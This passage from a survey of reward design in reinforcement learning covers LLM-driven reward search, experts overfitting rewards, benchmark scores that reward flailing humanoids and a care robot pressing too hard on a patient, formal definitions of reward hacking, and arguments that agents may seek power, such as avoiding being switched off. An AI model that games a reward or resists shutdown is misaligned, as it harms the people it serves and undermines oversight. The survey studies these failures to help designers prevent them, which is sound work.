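Eureka, R* and R²E search a larger space than a grid over fixed features, and the comparison with Language to Rewards suggests that this helps on complex tasks. But the model seems to choose most of the features in its first draft. On familiar robot tasks, those drafts resemble human-written rewards, and later rounds mostly adjust the numbers. Adding new terms is still important when every first draft fails.

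When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) nevertheless treats choosing the variables as a separate search. Its method keeps a table of how often each variable has appeared in a reward and how successful those rewards were, so the language model can explore beyond what it last tried.

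A designer can check what a language model's revisions contribute by keeping the terms of its best first draft fixed and using the remaining trials for a numerical search over their weights. If that search does as well as the revisions, the model's main contribution was the features.

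## What happens when the fitness measure or the features are wrong?

A designer can search well and still end up with a bad agent. The reward may suit only the agent and training setup used in the search. The fitness measure may leave out something the designer wants. The agent may also later encounter something absent from every test environment, so the trials gave no evidence of how the reward should treat it. More trials of the same kind cannot fix these failures, because all three can occur even if the designer knows every candidate's fitness exactly.

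### Rewards that suit only one agent

By definition, the optimal reward depends on the agent. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how strong this dependence can be in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They reused the world with food and water, split it into episodes of 200 steps, and defined fitness as the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. The reward was again a table with one weight for each combination of hunger and thirst. For each of 5,196 tables, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes, and they repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates.

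They compared rankings of the tables using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two settings rank a pair of tables in the same order only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averages over ten agents are noisy, and noise pulls τ toward zero, so the true agreement is probably higher. But the best tables did differ between settings. When the researchers compared the best table for one setting with the top three from another, over 1,000 new trials, it was significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

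One reward table gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents using it were free of hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps with γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99. This is probably because a constant reward of −1 is equivalent to raising the initial Q-values by 5 when γ = 0.8 and by 100 when γ = 0.99, so agents with the higher γ explore for much longer.

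The choice of algorithm mattered too. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (DDQN, A2C and PPO) with 107 handmade rewards, and τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked this reward because its scores differed so much, and in 30 new runs the gap shrank by almost half, with scores of roughly 139,000 and 15,000. For A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was fitness itself.

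A search is meant to fit the reward to an agent, and this does no harm while the designer keeps that agent. It becomes a problem when somebody reuses the reward with a new algorithm or uses it to compare algorithms. If performance drops when researchers remove a component of an agent, the component may have been useful, or the reward may have been fitted to the complete agent. A designer who expects the agent to change can average fitness over several algorithms and settings during the search, but this takes more training and probably produces a slightly worse reward for each algorithm and setting.

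### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design rewards for the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. There was a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 people worked on a 6 × 6 grid. Many struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

Participants tried about four rewards each. The researchers retested every reward with standard versions of three algorithms, and counted a person as having overfitted if a rejected reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 people they could assess, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One person's rejected reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, while the submitted one scored 1,031.

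This criterion is easy to meet. "Clearly" meant a lead of 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. With about three rejected rewards and three algorithms, each person had around nine chances to be counted. The 68% figure therefore shows that fitted rewards are common among experts, but it indicates only roughly how much performance they lose.

The other main finding does not depend on a learning algorithm. For each submitted reward, the researchers calculated the optimal policy and checked whether it achieved as much fitness as the optimal policy for the fitness-based reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that was wrong in at least some layouts.

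One of the reward functions that failed gave 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets about 0.5 per step. If it walks to the food and arrives before it gets thirsty, it can eat for about nine steps at 1 each, which earns 4.5 more than staying at the water. But it then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, which earns 0.55 less per step than staying. If the food is 3 steps away, the walk back loses 1.65, so the trip is still worthwhile. If the food is 9 steps away, the walk back loses 4.95, so the agent gets more reward by never eating.

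Most participants (83%) talked about rewards as a way of ranking situations from best to worst. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which makes a small reward for a harmless situation dangerous.

A reward that fails this test can still be useful. The best reward for the Acrobot arm would fail it, yet it helped a limited agent finish sooner. But these experts believed that their rewards described the task, whereas a search would have checked the agent's fitness in every layout. The study covered only one small task, so the percentages may not hold for others.

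### High scores for strange behaviour

A search can only be as good as its fitness measure. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched clips of simulated robots trained with rewards from the systems compared earlier. Without knowing which system had produced each clip, they rated it for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected).

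| Tasks | Clips | Correlation of completion ratings with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World robot arms | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo control tasks | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax care robots | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench walking and crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

The benchmark's scores agreed well with human judgement for robot arms but poorly for care robots and humanoids. Of the 67 humanoid policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Some flailed their limbs frantically. The high-scoring policies were not unusually bad, since the raters gave the lowest possible mark in 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids. But the benchmark gave them high scores for behaviour that hardly anyone would call walking or crawling.

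Training sometimes finds odd policies by accident, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backward and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward. DeepMind (2020) likewise attributes such loopholes generally to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

An unnatural gait may not matter to a designer who only wants speed. The failure was clearer for a care robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on the benchmark's second reward, which is meant to represent human preferences.

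This study was very small. Both raters were authors who knew its purpose, and they produced 300 usable ratings of 257 clips. They agreed fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 over the 24 clips both rated) but less well on naturalness (0.54 over 17 clips). The humanoid results come from only two tasks. A few examples are enough to prove that these scores can be wrong, but too few to estimate how often.

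Replacing the score with a judge that watches videos does not solve the problem. Force is hard to see, and some camera angles hid whether the robot was touching the patient. When the researchers also tested a vision-language model as a judge, its ratings of the highest-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice as much as the human ratings did. Some of that gap may be due to imperfections in the benchmark score, but it would be hard to distinguish good policies from very good ones in a search that relies on such a judge.

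### When can one reward safely stand in for another?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when improving an agent by one measure can make it worse by another. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and any change that raises one total leaves the other at least as high as before.

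Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the reward function gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic gets more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. If it gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, no such conflict arises, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Any plan that gets more reward cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for skipping the kitchen.

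That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a reward of 0, while one that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, gets 0.5. The owner values the first at 1 and the second at 0.5, so the robot the owner prefers gets the lower reward.

The general result holds for the same reason. With a table of rewards, a policy's expected total is w·μ, where w is the reward weights and μ is the policy's visit counts. If policies can be random, the possible visit counts fill a solid region, so from a point inside it the agent can move slightly in any direction within that region. Suppose the designer's true weights are (1, 1) and the reward uses (1, 0). A small step in the direction (1, −2) raises the reward by 1 unit but changes the true value by 1 − 2 = −1 unit. Such a step exists whenever the two sets of weights point in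 different directions within the region. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same total.

Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because these sets also contain small solid regions. But a useful unhackable substitute reward does exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this theorem, which is that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result to simulators. On large sets of policies, an imperfect simulator will almost always rank some pair in the opposite order from the real world, so fitness measured in simulation has the same weakness as a substitute reward.

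These theorems apply to two steps of a reward search: from reward to fitness, and from fitness to what the designer wants. Almost every searched reward is hackable with respect to fitness. The recency reward for the hidden-worm agent is hackable because an agent could collect plenty of it without eating. It still worked well because the search measured what that agent did instead of relying on reward and fitness to agree. The second step has no similar check unless somebody looks at the resulting behaviour.

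The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One misordered pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, even if no learning algorithm would ever find those policies. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine cases, so hackable rewards often cause no visible harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and proposes another definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the original one to just two policies, the newly trained one and a reference, which a designer can compare directly.

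### Lava that the designer never saw

The designer may also have a good fitness measure but test it in too few kinds of environment. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Its designer chooses weights that make it hurry and keep off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered, and drives into it.

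Their solution is to treat the chosen weights as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers tend to choose weights that produce good behaviour in the training environment, so the choice carries information about that environment only. Let w̃ be the chosen weights, w a guess at the true ones, and μ(w̃) the expected feature totals of a robot that uses w̃ in training. The probability that a designer with true weights w would choose w̃ is

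P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·μ(w̃)) / Σ_v exp(β w·μ(v))

where v runs over all the weights the designer could have chosen, and β sets how reliably the designer picks good ones. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each w.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of μ is zero for every choice. The lava weight in w is therefore multiplied by zero throughout the formula, and the robot's beliefs about that weight don't change. If the designer wrote a lava weight of 0, the robot learns nothing from it.

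Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, and each square of dirt reduces the reward by 1. The robot can take a short route over 6 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, or a long one over 12 squares of dirt.

| Lava weight | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −12 |
| 0 | −6 | −12 |
| 10 | 14 | −12 |
| Average | −6 | −12 |
| Worst case | −26 | −12 |

A robot that treats the written weight of 0 as correct takes the short route. So does one that averages over its uncertainty about the weight, because that gives the same result as using the average weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare worst cases, which makes it take the long route. Comparing worst cases would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

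They tested this in small simulated worlds where 5% of the squares were lava. When each terrain had its own feature, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava. It also handled a trap in which lava matched the target on one sensor and grass on another. In harder versions, the robot got 50 noisy readings per square and no lava feature. The method still worked well if the designer had fitted the reward directly to those readings, but all methods did much worse if the designer had first sorted the terrain with a classifier. No people took part in the tests. The researchers chose their planning method after trying several on the two simpler versions.

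A reward search is even more exposed to this problem than a designer who writes the weights by hand, because a person would probably leave the weight of an unused feature at zero. If no test environment contains lava, every lava weight gives the same fitness, so a random search may return a large positive one. The designer can reduce this risk by setting the weight of any feature that never varied during the search to zero. But zero is also a guess, and the robot went into the lava because its lava weight was zero.

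### Asking about the second-best choice

Sometimes the feature is present in training but never affects the best choice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants a program to buy her plane tickets. She dislikes stops and overnight flights. Once she has penalised price and stops, the program picks the right ticket from the training list, a $7 nonstop flight, so she considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the program buys one from the next list.

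Alice's final weights show only that the $7 flight was best. In active inverse reward design, the program therefore asks her to choose between a few reward functions that would lead to other tickets. One might pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. If she prefers the second and the flights are otherwise alike, she is willing to pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. The program picks each question so that the answer will provide the most information on average. In another type of question, Alice sets one or a few weights while the program fixes the rest.

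Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with 20 features in two simulated tasks, choosing flights and moving around a grid of hot and cold objects. They measured how much value the agent lost in 100 new environments. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively choosing the questions improved them further. The method could also use questions about linear rewards to infer a true reward that included products of features.

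The simulated designers made errors exactly as the method assumed, so these results are close to a best case. As the researchers point out, the method still cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from training, so it would not help with the lava. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method by asking new questions whenever a batch of new environments arrives, and the agent plans cautiously until the answers come in.

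Another option is to look for environments before deployment that would help the designer learn about the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) chooses environments by how much the designer would learn from them. With simulated designers, this worked better than choosing at random or choosing the environments that looked hardest. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led a self-driving car to crash. The designer of a reward search could add such environments to the set used to measure fitness.

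### Why arbitrary weights may favour keeping options open

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that even when some weights are arbitrary, the resulting behaviour often leans in one direction.

Suppose Pac-Man can die at once or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four. An agent that picks the most valuable outcome stays alive under two-thirds of the assignments, simply because it can reach more outcomes by staying alive than by dying.

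The argument also applies to agents that are not optimisers. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. An agent is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its parameters lead it to favour A, swapping some of them would make it favour B. If there are n such swaps for every setting that favours A, and they all lead to different settings, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The result covers agents that choose at random and some that learn by trial and error, but not an agent that does the same thing whatever its parameters are.

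Turner and Tadepalli also apply the theorem to a reward made of weighted features. Their example is an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that gets a reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet it holds at the end. The first room contains only a key. If the agent can explore the next three rooms and all its weights are positive and different, it will stay in the first room only if a key is worth more than a sword. Swapping those two weights makes it leave, so at least as many weight settings lead it to leave as to stay. An agent too weak to find its way out stays under every setting, and the theorem does not apply.

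The conclusion depends on symmetry. The rearranged versions of each setting must count equally and belong to the set of allowed parameters. If a designer only considers reward functions that reward the agent for shutting down when asked, swapping that reward with another produces a function outside the set, and the theorem no longer supports the conclusion. Selecting for fitness also breaks the symmetry, because the search chooses weights based on how they make the agent behave. The argument applies best to weights that the tests did not constrain.

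Turner and Tadepalli's result also does not show that trained agents will seek power. They note that training with a reward may not produce an agent that pursues that reward in new situations. They speculate, with supporting examples, that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. "Power" here means access to many outcomes, and seeking it can be as harmless as leaving a room. In a reward search, errors in unconstrained weights may not cancel out, so the designer should check for behaviour that keeps options open, such as avoiding being switched off, if the agent is capable of it.

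### Why search anyway?

The usual alternative to a formal search is an informal one. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same in all eight driving projects whose researchers described their process. These researchers wrote a linear reward and adjusted its weights or features until the car drove in a way that satisfied them. This is also a search over weighted features, but its fitness measure is the researchers' unwritten judgment, which nobody else can inspect or apply to another agent.

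Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The optimal reward problem starts with the same separation, between fitness and reward. Keeping the two separate lets the designer change the agent, search for a new reward and judge the result by the same standard as before. Skalse and colleagues make a compatible recommendation based on their theorems, which is to treat a learned reward as a way to obtain a policy and have people validate that policy before using it.

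Writing the standard down also lets a search optimise for it, and a search that tries thousands of rewards is more likely to find a loophole in the fitness measure than a person who tries four. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that better search will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Comparing fitness with people's stated preferences can reveal where the two differ, but *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that its own version of this check may mislead if people's statements don't reflect what they want.

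But an explicit measure can be tested before any training. The two handwritten policies for the hopping and rocking humanoids were enough to expose the fault in the benchmark's reward. A designer can likewise script any behaviour that ought to score badly, such as pressing too hard on a patient's arm, check its score, and correct the fitness measure if needed before starting the search. The designer can also keep a second measure out of the search, such as the care benchmark's preference reward, and use it to look for problems the first one missed.
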